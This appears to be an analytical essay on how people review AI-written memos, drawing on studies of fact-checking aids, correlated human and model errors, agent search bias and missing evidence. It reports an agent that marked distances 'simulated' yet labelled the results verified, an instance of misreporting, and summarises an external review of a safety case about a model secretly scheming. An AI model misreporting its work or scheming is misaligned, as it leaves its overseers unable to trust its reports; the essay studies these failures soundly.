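Evidence helps only if someone reads it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. A language model had judged each claim true or false and given a certainty score, and four of its eight verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could click boxes on the same screen to open two short documents the model had used. They then had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

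Participants could tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones reasonably well, using 73.4% of the correct ones, but they still used 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Choosing "more research" is also weaker than spotting an error, since participants chose it for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too.

One claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at football's Euro 2020. The AI judged this true, but one of its two documents names three captains who did wear one and adds that Ronaldo was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". Anyone who read that document, which is three sentences long, could see the mistake.

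Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three opened none. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was a link to another website, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for some health questions. People also rarely check references in the chat systems they use every day. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Users mostly stayed satisfied, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

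Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their documents were short and already on the screen, and the explanations referred to them. People may also take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions, though the 7% for health makes that less convincing. Convenience is probably the main reason, and designers of review screens can easily change it.

Explanations seemed to reduce checking. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a plain-language explanation, depending on its type. But unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the explanations quoting the evidence, which lets a reader see when the quotation and the conclusion don't match. One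 participant wrote that the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. These testers read the evidence so closely that they often ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to bring people's attention back to the AI.

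In most offices, reviewers are more likely to skip the sources than to read too much of them. The catch rates in the table above cover only people who appeared to look at their aid, because Irons and colleagues removed the other responses. If a reviewer opens the source for one answer in four and catches 74% of the mistakes in those answers, they catch fewer than one in five of all the mistakes by reading sources. An obvious reason to skip the source is time. At 45.8 seconds per answer, a memo with 40 statements takes about half an hour to check, and that speed was measured with three short articles, so checking against an annual report would probably take longer.

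### What a regulator thinks reviewers should see

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The conditions come from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the authority to use it, intentions that fit the role, and "access to the relevant information needed to understand and evaluate the system's decisions".

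That last condition is close to what defenders of reading the AI's evidence want. A reviewer who gets only the memo can't evaluate it, however much authority they have. EDPS adds that systems should give a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision. It also warns against showing too much, and says explanations can increase over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

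One of its examples is a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestions were wrong, even though they had the X-ray images in front of them and were trained to read them.

For this reason EDPS is interested in the order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the AI's answer. Some radiology departments encourage doctors to make a first judgment before they see the AI's. EDPS wants auditors to examine whether that works better in a given setting. A company could do the same with the supplier memo by giving a reviewer the three articles and the question about strikes, and showing them the agent's paragraph only after they have written their own sentence. A reviewer who has just written "one-year deal, ends in May" is unlikely to accept "two-year" from the agent.

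EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. In one version, two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's verdict. This should help with the pay deal, because each reader has a separate chance of noticing the term. It won't help with the dropped orders if both work from the same tool output. The condition about "relevant information" doesn't specify whether that information should come from the system's own inputs or from elsewhere, so a company could meet it with a complete log.

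### What the experiments counted as a mistake

The catch rates of 74% and 81% apply only to errors in reading the evidence, not to mistakes in general, because the experiments treated the evidence as correct. Irons and colleagues define the task as judging whether answers are accurate "relative to the source text", and they scored it that way. For example, the capercaillie article reports that extra food for predators cut nest losses from 53% to 22%. If the true figure had been 32%, a participant who accepted the article's 22% would still have earned a point, and an ecologist who knew better and rejected it would have lost one. The researchers also deliberately chose an obscure subject so that people would have to rely on the material in front of them.

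Warren and colleagues went further in the same direction. They told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable, to consider only the information provided and to set aside what they already knew. They removed source names so that opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and they set the time limit partly to discourage outside research. These choices are sensible for an experiment about how people use evidence, but they meant that participants couldn't earn credit for doubting it.

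Another claim in the study shows how much this check leaves out. The AI judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Both documents were marketing text from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags. To catch the AI's mistake, a participant only had to notice the words "but not all tea bags" in one of them. The same document states that a single standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastic particles. The task did not require participants to check that figure or to consider whether a company selling plastic-free tea bags is a good source for it.

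Many participants complained that they couldn't fully trust documents without knowing who had written them, and some tried to guess from the format, the style and especially the use of statistics. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", though nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable. Warren and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone had made the documents look credible. Trusting documents because they contain numbers would hurt a reviewer of the supplier memo, where the most misleading evidence is a pair of exact numbers, 200 and 192.

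The AI judges worked under the same limit, because people had marked the errors by comparing each answer with its source. Kumar and colleagues did test one kind of bad evidence, by replacing the true source with a document of similar length from a different question. The judge then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the true source and 12.4 with no source.

An unrelated document is easier to recognise as wrong than a false press release, but something similar could happen in an office. Suppose the agent had somehow written, correctly, that the second production line will not start until the autumn. A careful reviewer would open the two newspaper articles, find that both report the line as running, and change the memo to match. A reviewer who checks more carefully against faulty evidence is more likely to delete a true statement that contradicts it.

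The experiment by Si and colleagues comes closest, almost by accident, to measuring what happens when the evidence is at fault. Their retrieval program found all the evidence needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. For the rest, the ten paragraphs it retrieved lacked some or all of that evidence, which is the simplest kind of evidence error. On those claims, the accuracy of GPT-3.5's explanations fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people also did worse in every group that had the paragraphs or text GPT-3.5 had written from them.

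The group that saw only the claims showed no such drop, which suggests that these claims were not simply harder. The gap in the evidence lowered the accuracy of both the model and its reviewers. One participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. They found a couple of tours in the passages but no total, and decided the claim was true. Si and colleagues had asked participants not to search the internet, so this person had no way to find the number.

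The comparison with the pilots predicts this pattern, though the experiments show it only on a small scale and only for missing evidence. None of them includes a source that is complete, relevant and false, such as the press release. How much a company benefits from a good catch rate for reading errors therefore depends on how common evidence errors are in its work, and the experiments can't show that because the researchers set the error rates themselves. The experiments also don't show what reviewers with information of their own could add, since the designs kept such information out as far as possible.

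Reviewers at work have one advantage over the participants in the study by Warren and colleagues, because they can usually see where a document comes from. A reviewer who knows that a tea company wrote the page about tea bags can discount it, and a reviewer of the supplier memo might be just as wary of a newspaper's account of a company's plans. None of these experiments measured how often people do that. Knowing the source would also do little to make a reviewer question the 96% on-time record, because that figure comes from the manufacturer's own order database, which a reviewer would normally have no reason to doubt.

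## The view that the comparison fails for open-ended knowledge work

On a third view, Aeroperú 603 is a poor guide to open-ended knowledge work, such as market research, policy analysis or the supplier memo, where nobody has settled in advance which facts matter or what a right answer looks like. One difference is that a reviewer who learns that a tea company wrote the page about tea bags can look for a better one, whereas the pilots had no such freedom. Some of the other differences also leave an office reviewer much better placed than the pilots, and others leave the reviewer worse placed.

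### A reviewer can stop, ask and wait

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight and applies it to air traffic control, where aircraft "cannot be parked or paused". A memo can be set aside, so its reviewer has time to run a search, phone someone or wait.

Waiting can answer a question that no document will. If the manufacturer orders only January's 10,000 castings and 6,000 arrive, it has good reason to think the second production line is idle, and it is only 4,000 castings short. If it had committed to the whole order with no other supplier lined up, it could be 24,000 short by the end of June. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI that writes, defends and attacks software, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how much an AI may do unsupervised, because it "converts an error into a cost".

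In an example by Gaube and colleagues, an air traffic controller reviews the output of software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and proposes new routes. One weakness Gaube and colleagues list is that the software may lack information the controller has. Controllers can compare its predictions with alerts from ground staff and with flight strips, which record each flight's details, and they can ask the pilot. If this information doesn't fit the predictions, they can change the recommendation, ignore it or switch the function off.

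That is a far better position than the one in Lima, where the controller read out an altitude that came from the aircraft itself. The example illustrates a framework, so it isn't evidence of how often real controllers catch errors this way, but it does describe a good reviewer for the supplier memo. A purchasing manager who remembers the cancelled orders will doubt a 96% on-time record, while someone from finance who has only the log probably won't. A company loses this advantage if it gives memos to whoever is free, because it depends on what the particular reviewer knows.

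### Knowledge formed by another route

Ghanem makes a more general case for human reviewers. Models that share training data, a model family or tools are likely to make the same mistakes, so one can't be relied on to catch another's. People learn by a different process, from different material and with different aims, so they should be less likely to overlook the same errors as a model.

People share blind spots too, because they study the same textbooks and copy the same habits. Ghanem concedes this, citing Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. But the argument depends on a person's misses being less closely tied to the model's than another model's would be, not on people being independent of each other.

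Ghanem proposes measuring this for each pair by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own mistakes by their miss rate on mistakes that someone planted separately. A ratio of 1 means independence. If a reviewer misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the AI's, the ratio is 3, and a test with planted errors would make the reviewer look much more useful than they are.

Ghanem reports no measurements, but other researchers have compared the errors of people and models on the same questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and took the majority answer of three people on each. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and models on spotting synthetic legal evidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts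 with GPT-5's, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models with each other.

| Task | Correlation between a human's errors and a model's | Correlation between two models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related judgments (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic legal evidence (*Can You Trust What You See?*) | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Results of social science experiments (Byun and Wilder) | 0.22 | |
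| Forecasting questions (Byun and Wilder) | 0.96 | |
| Forecasting questions (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | | 0.77 |

The two studies that measured both kinds of pair support Ghanem, although the measures differ a little between rows. Much of the 0.96 may come from outcomes that nobody expected, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Byun and Wilder tried five prompts meant to make GPT-5 reason differently from people. An instruction to be contrarian cut the correlation to 0.50, but the other four didn't lower it.

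Even at the lower correlations, people and AI are often wrong on the same questions. The figures from Shi and colleagues imply that the people and the model were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite research on breast screening in which AI also had difficulty with the lesions that radiologists found difficult.

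*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports results on a more open-ended task, in which 48 experts and a pair of specially trained models judged 89 research pitches. The experts' majority and the models were both wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent. But the experts were right on only 37 of the 89, and independent errors help only if the second judge is accurate enough to be worth following.

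Reviewers can also become less independent once they have seen the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues tested people on questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. They were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% of the time when they saw the model's suggestions, though Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop. Someone who reviews a finished memo has also seen the AI's answer first, which is why Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

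In the supplier case, a reviewer's outside knowledge may have the same origin as the memo. A reviewer who read about the second line in the newspaper a month ago will feel that they already knew about it, and may take the memo as confirmation, even though the newspaper story and the memo both came from the press release.

### The agent's queries choose its evidence

A blocked static port gives false readings, but always of the same quantity. An AI agent, however, decides what to look for, which results to open and when to stop, and what it finds early influences all three decisions. In the tests reported in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, when they select evidence, before they interpret it.

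Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about small invented worlds, such as who directed a fictional symposium. One document on the first page of results named the right person and another named the wrong one. Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the researchers instead placed all the evidence in the prompt, they found no effect of order in nine of the ten. The fault arose while the models were searching, so a test that hands a model its documents would have missed it.

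In another test the user added a wrong guess, saying they weren't sure and asking the model to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then became 55.5 points less likely to find any document that contradicted the guess, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly. Three of Anthropic's models showed no detectable effect. A fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the contradicting documents as often as before but gave more wrong answers.

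Luna's failure is worse for the reviewer than Haiku's. Haiku made a reading error, and anyone who opens the documents in its log can see the conflict. After a run like Luna's, the documents may all agree with the guess because the agent never retrieved any that disagree. If the director had asked, "I think this supplier can manage it, can you check?", the agent might have searched for news of the second line and not for complaints about late castings. The reviewer would then find only articles that support the memo.

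Telling models to search harder only partly solves the problem. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the documents with contrary evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

These worlds had only 19 to 29 very short documents each. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a public research agent on 36 questions, each with a fixed set of documents on either side. Some runs ranked the supporting documents first, and others the opposing ones. In 49% of runs, the first two documents the agent read pointed in a different direction from the full set. The rankings were deliberately lopsided, so ordinary searches should do better. But by the fourth round, 64% of the paired runs had moved on to different queries, although each pair had started with the same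 one.

They also devised a way to correct for a one-sided search. It needs a complete list of the available documents, fixed in advance, and the probability that the agent would select each one. If the agent could never have reached some of the documents, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. On a scale from −1 (all evidence against) to 1 (all evidence in favour), the width of the range is twice the unreachable share, so it is 0.6 when 30% of the documents are out of reach. Nobody knows that share for a search of the open web.

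### Omissions that leave no trace

A reviewer can read the agent's logged queries and look for obvious searches that are missing. But the log won't list a page that the search never returned, such as one in the annual report about a shutdown in March. The memo's citations will still all check out. Xiao and colleagues note that a reader can't tell from a report whether its slant came from what the search returned, what the agent opened or when it stopped.

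Some omissions happen later, when the model has the evidence but leaves part of it out. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans that each contained a lung nodule and something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, now superseded, almost always reported the emergency. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

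A reviewer who has the evidence can catch this kind of omission because the emergency appears there. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI critic given an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. But the reviewer's question must also be open-ended. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. Someone who checks each sentence of the memo against its source is also doing a narrow task and could easily miss a line in the annual report about a dispute with the supplier's bank, whereas an altimeter that omitted the altitude would have a visibly empty dial.

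### No single number and no agreed answer

The pilots could at least see two speeds disagree. One reader may take the supplier memo's conclusion, that the supplier "can deliver", to mean 10,000 castings every month, while another takes it to mean 60,000 by the end of June. A supplier that sends everything in the last two weeks would meet the June total but miss the monthly one. Ghanem points out that an automatic check compares work with a stated requirement and can't establish whether that requirement is the right one. Someone with authority over the purpose of the work has to decide that.

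A team of six ran into this problem when it reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the team had to write its own definition before it could test the claim: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

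DeepMind had argued that a model could cause severe harm only if it matched the best humans at acting unnoticed. The reviewers found two counter-examples from ordinary software, which they could not have found from DeepMind's evidence alone. In 2012 a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Neither failure involved concealment. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly counts as severe by the reviewers' own definition, but one case is enough to cast doubt on DeepMind's claim.

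Reviewers of knowledge work can challenge the question as well as the answer, which a pilot checking an altitude does not need to do. But this also means that two competent reviewers may disagree with no fact to settle the disagreement.

### No second instrument certified in advance

The Boeing 757 already had a radar altimeter, and the crew had a procedure to follow when its alarm sounded. Gaube and colleagues describe similar preparation in air traffic control. Software needs formal verification and a hazard analysis, changes often run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them, and many organisations keep a basic backup system that can bring every aircraft down safely. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a rule that the tools engineers use to build airborne software must pass a qualification process, which is stricter for tools that could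 do more damage.

Nobody has tested how well the purchasing manager's memory works as a check. Amoei and colleagues work out what it would take to test a second reader properly in a hospital. Clinicians and a model would diagnose each case without each other's help, and the hospital would score both against a reference and count how often both got the same case wrong. With the error rates and pass mark in their example, two readers whose errors were independent would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. A company that assesses a few dozen suppliers a year will never collect that many cases, and it has no reference to score most of its memos against.

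Engineers also know which instruments share a port because the aircraft's drawings show it, but there is no equivalent record of which documents derive from the same text. Other professions have rules for handling reports that share a source. Metales and colleagues note that the two-source rule in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the Cochrane Handbook, a guide for people who review medical evidence, which calls for linking all the reports of one study. Medical reviewers can use trial registrations to help them do this, but a press release has no identifying number that remains when it is rewritten. Some documents are also written to mislead, and according to *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible one can lead a research agent to a confident, well-cited but wrong conclusion.

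### Errors that stay hidden, and too little time

The false altitude ended in a crash that nobody could overlook, and investigators then found the tape. A bad memo may never lead to such an obvious failure. If the manufacturer turns down a supplier that would have delivered on time, it will never find out. If the castings arrive late, people may blame the strike. Byun and Wilder make a similar point about science, where a researcher can easily ask a model to predict the results of many experiments but has to run them to learn how good the predictions were. Reviewers who rarely hear about their mistakes have little chance to learn from them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work also weakens the skills that oversight requires, especially for rare events.

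Volume makes this worse. At the speed Irons and colleagues measured, checking 20 memos of 40 statements each would take ten hours, not counting any search outside the evidence. Reviewing DeepMind's argument, a single document, took about four person-months. Ghanem predicts that when volume is high, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than approving every item, because people who approve everything soon stop checking properly. This is still a hypothesis, though older research on automation suggests the same. Checking only a sample would also mean that nobody reads most of the memos.

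### Whether the common-cause logic survives

Someone who accepts the comparison with the pilots can reply that a reviewer who telephones the purchasing department has stopped relying on shared evidence and turned to an independent reference, just as the crew could have turned to the radar altimeter. On this account, the differences between the two cases affect how much effort a check takes and whether people habitually make it, but they don't change the logic of common causes.

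Ghanem's mathematics supports the reply. It has the same structure as the joint-miss formula and applies to any two checkers on any task. The covariance may differ in size for knowledge work, but the formula still includes it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about teams of AI agents: three agents that share a document collection or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest.

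So the claim that the comparison fails outright is too strong. A reviewer who checks only the log approves the 96% for the same reason that the controller confirmed 9,700 feet. The comparison also holds for the agent's choice of evidence, because a reviewer who reads only what the agent selected is limited by that selection. The time needed for outside checks matters too, since a reviewer with 20 memos to approve by the evening may be allowed to phone someone but have no time to do it.

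The reply doesn't remove one difference. The flight had a physical fault, and a close enough look at the static ports would have revealed the tape. Suppose instead that every document behind the memo is accurate and every query ran correctly, but the agent never looked for planned closures and so missed the shutdown in March. A reviewer could inspect each item in the log without finding anything wrong. The agent and the reviewer still share the miss, so the formula holds. But a second measurement of the altitude would have helped the pilots, whereas this reviewer has to think of a question nobody has asked, such as when the supplier's furnaces close for maintenance.

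## How often the fault lies in the shared evidence

People on all three sides could agree that a reviewer with the agent's evidence can catch the misread pay deal and will probably approve the 96%. They would still disagree about how common each kind of mistake is. A company should pay for more careful reading if nearly all errors in AI work resemble the pay deal, but it should spend some of that money on information from other sources if a large share resemble the 96%.

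### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, an AI system has made 100 errors in a batch of memos. A reviewer with the shared evidence catches 70% of the reading errors and 5% of the evidence errors. The 70% is a little below what people managed with the source text in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The company can then pay for one more check. It can hire a second reviewer, who reads the same evidence and catches the same percentages of the remaining errors, or consult an outside reference that reveals 60% of the remaining evidence errors and none of the reading errors.

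| Errors remaining | If 40 of the 100 are evidence errors | If 5 of the 100 are evidence errors |
|---|---|---|
| After one reviewer | 56 | 33.3 |
| After a second reviewer of the same evidence | 41.5 | 13.1 |
| After the outside reference instead | 33.2 | 30.4 |

With 40 evidence errors, the first reviewer misses 18 reading errors and 38 evidence errors. The second reviewer catches most of those reading errors but very few of the evidence errors. With only 5 evidence errors, the first reviewer misses 28.5 reading errors and fewer than 5 evidence errors, so there are very few evidence errors left to find by checking against the outside reference.

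Somewhere between these mixes the two checks do equally well. Call the number of evidence errors s. The second reviewer removes 70% of the 30% of reading errors that remain, plus 5% of the 95% of evidence errors that remain. The outside reference removes 60% of that same 95%. The two are equal when

0.21 × (100 − s) + 0.0475 × s = 0.57 × s

which gives 21 = 0.7325 × s, so s is about 29. If fewer than 29 of the 100 errors are evidence errors, the second reviewer is the better buy.

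The 29% break-even assumes that the second reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each error the first one missed, which is generous because people tend to miss the same hard cases. If the second reviewer catches only 35% of those errors, the break-even falls to 17%. It rises to 36% if an outside check costs as much as two more reviewers, and to 47% if the outside reference catches 30% of evidence errors instead of 60%. Under any of these assumptions, a company should hire the second reviewer if evidence errors make up a tenth of its total, and use an outside check if they make up half.

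Nobody seems to have measured the share for work like the supplier memo. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a closely related quantity, the beta factor for audits of AI agents, as unmeasured. But several research groups have traced errors in similar kinds of work, with some results above 29 and some below.

### When the AI writes the evidence

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is convenient for this purpose because the evidence is a single document that anyone can reread. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI agent that reviews papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The agent reads one section at a time and logs the paper's claims along with its own open questions and notes. Only the latest section stays in the model's input, so the agent depends on its log for everything earlier. The software rejects any strength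 or weakness in the finished review that cites no log entries.

Two people audited 120 of these points, taken from reviews of 30 papers, and the 172 log entries the points cited. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Overall, 84.2% of the points passed both tests. Of the 19 points that failed, only two lacked support in the log, so at least 17 failed purely because the log misdescribed the paper.

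Whether those 17 errors count as evidence errors depends on what the reviewer is given. The agent made them while reading the paper, so a reviewer who has the paper can find them by comparing carefully. A reviewer who has only the review and the log will find that everything matches, because the log contains the same mistakes. Evidence errors therefore make up either none of the errors in the same output or about 90% of them. Companies often give reviewers a tidy log instead of a long document to save time, and this can lead reviewers to approve many errors they could have caught with the document.

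The errors aren't easy to spot, even with the paper in hand. Many were numbers that the agent had copied from the wrong row or column of a table. Of these misreadings, 60% came from tables with merged or multi-level headings, which a tired human can also misread. In other cases the agent recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that isn't in the paper.

The audit treated the papers as correct. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues gave their agent 115 papers into which Gurevych and Nils Dycke had inserted one logical error each for an earlier study. The agent's reviews mentioned the error in 27% of cases, compared with 2% to 21% for the other automated reviewers. Sometimes the agent had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review.

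These inserted errors are evidence errors for anyone who relies on the paper, and the 27% detection rate is well above the 5% in the invented example. If human reviewers matched it, the break-even would rise from 29 to about 47. But when an error makes a finding contradict the results in the same paper, a reviewer can see the contradiction by reading the paper. Nothing in the tool output shows that the 40 orders are missing, so even 5% may be optimistic for faults like that.

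### Passages that never reach the model

An agent's log can be accurate even when the agent hasn't read the passage that matters. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the claims reviewers make about a paper. It splits a review into single claims, retrieves passages from the paper for each, and asks a language model whether the passages support the claim. To learn why the models made errors, the researchers took 500 claims directly from 100 papers, so that "supported" was always the right verdict, and inspected 30 errors from each of five models.

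| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the right passage but rejected the claim over a fine detail | 83 | 55.3% |
| The right passage was not among those retrieved | 54 | 36.0% |
| The software could not read the model's verdict | 13 | 8.7% |

A missing passage is an evidence error, and 36% is above the break-even. That figure is weak guidance for staffing a review, though.

 

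In all 150 errors, a model failed to confirm a true claim, so the errors don't show why models accept false ones. The researchers also took the same number of errors from each model, regardless of its error rate, and assumed the paper was correct, which ruled out false evidence as a cause.

A missing passage is also the easiest evidence error to fix, because the rest of the document is usually available. A reviewer of the supplier memo who opens the whole annual report, rather than only the retrieved pages, can find the note about the March shutdown. Giving the model the whole document is a less reliable fix. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 86.6% of the claims correctly when given the full paper, and between 81.8% and 90.4% when given retrieved passages, depending on the search method.

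Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had two language models label 800 claims from real reviews, with a person settling disagreements. The models judged each claim once from the paper alone and once from the authors' discussion with their reviewers. They could not decide 359 claims (45%) from the paper alone, compared with 84 from the discussion. The two labels agreed for only 175 claims (22%), so the choice of evidence changed most of the verdicts even though the same models did the judging. The discussion can't be taken as the truth either, because some of the claims were opinions and authors have an interest in defending their work.

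The experiment by Si and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 used Wikipedia passages to judge claims, gives another estimate. The model erred more often when the search had missed some of the evidence, which implies that about 27% of its mistakes were on those claims. But it would have got some of them wrong anyway. If it had done so at its ordinary rate of 19.6%, the missing evidence would explain only about 11% of its mistakes, well below the break-even.

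### Long tasks

An agent that takes dozens of steps has more chances to get a bad tool output, but also more chances to make mistakes with good information. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating AI agents, mostly on research questions, and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure.

| Where the failure began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision on adequate information | 40 | 42% |
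| An invented fact or result | 25 | 26% |
| A misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| A faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| A tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| A defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| An outside system | 1 | 1% |

The reading errors in the top three rows account for 79% of the runs, and tools and outside systems account for 8%. The other 12 runs went wrong because the agents had a garbled or defective task. Even if those count as evidence errors, the share of evidence errors is only 21%. On these figures, a company with one reviewer should hire another before it looks for outside references.

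In 68 of the 95 runs, the logs contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it only seven times. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In other runs, an agent gave a tool a dummy value, such as a placeholder instead of an access key, and the tool reported success. A reviewer who read those lines could have stopped the run. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and that rechecking the agents' beliefs against the outside environment could have caught 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with either safeguard to test these estimates.

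A language model traced the faults without a human annotator. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's choice of origin was within one step of theirs in 52 of those. This agreement is reassuring about when the faults began, but less so about whether each was a bad decision or a bad tool.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. The runs used test questions and programming problems whose right answers were settled beforehand. Question writers need reliable sources for those answers, so the agents probably met few false press releases. And if a question's author had relied on a false page, an agent that copied the page would have passed. The 1% figure for outside systems may therefore be far too low for the supplier memo.

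### Authentic records of only part of the facts

Truncated records are hard to count because nothing in them looks wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a check by Certisyn, a company that sells verification infrastructure, in which 2.4% of the web addresses led to pages that were possibly truncated. Certisyn knew about these only because it had kept track of its tool's limit. The risk per page is small, but an agent reads many pages. If each of 20 pages carried a 2.4% risk, unrelated to the others, the chance that at least one was partial would be about 38%. Most cuts would probably remove nothing that matters to the question.

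In Certisyn's data, 298 pages changed between two observations, and 294 of them kept exactly the same length. A program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. A reviewer who opens a live page to see what the agent read can also miss changes, because a page that looks the same may have a new date or figure.

*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) describes small files that each record one change to a public register and let any reader confirm that nobody has altered the file. Five rules classify each change, and four of them depend on the register's earlier state, such as a previous enrolment figure or the text of a deleted item. The files omit that earlier state, so a reader can confirm that a file is intact but can't check a classification made under those four rules. The paper proposes publishing the missing inputs with the files, together with a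 separately written checking program.

Another remedy is to write the gaps down. In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a format for recording tests of AI agents, each record includes a list of what the test could not capture, drawn from a catalogue of 48 standard limitations. The software rejects any limitation not in the catalogue. Like the scope statements that Ghanem and Al-Bander want, such a list covers only gaps that somebody foresaw.

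These examples, and the silent faults that Dip and colleagues found in 11 of 15 public research services, show that records are sometimes incomplete. We can't infer from them how many wrong answers result, because an agent may never ask for the missing part.

### Whether models filter out bad sources

If AI systems discounted unreliable sources, few errors in those sources would reach a memo, so the share of errors that come from the evidence would be low. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with six models in more than a million trials. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure, such as a company's customer retention, and then gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how it justified its number.

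In one version, the justification was impossible because the source reported a 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for sampling error) only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate near 75%, a sample that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. The models spotted the flaw 95% to 100% of the time when they were shown this claim alone and told to review the statistics.

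Within the thread, the models mostly accepted the impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured how far a model's estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) towards the dissenter's figure (1). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Across the six models, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious and "something seems off", but its estimate was still 52% to 55%, more than four-fifths of the way from the other sources' average of about 82% to the dissenter's 49%.

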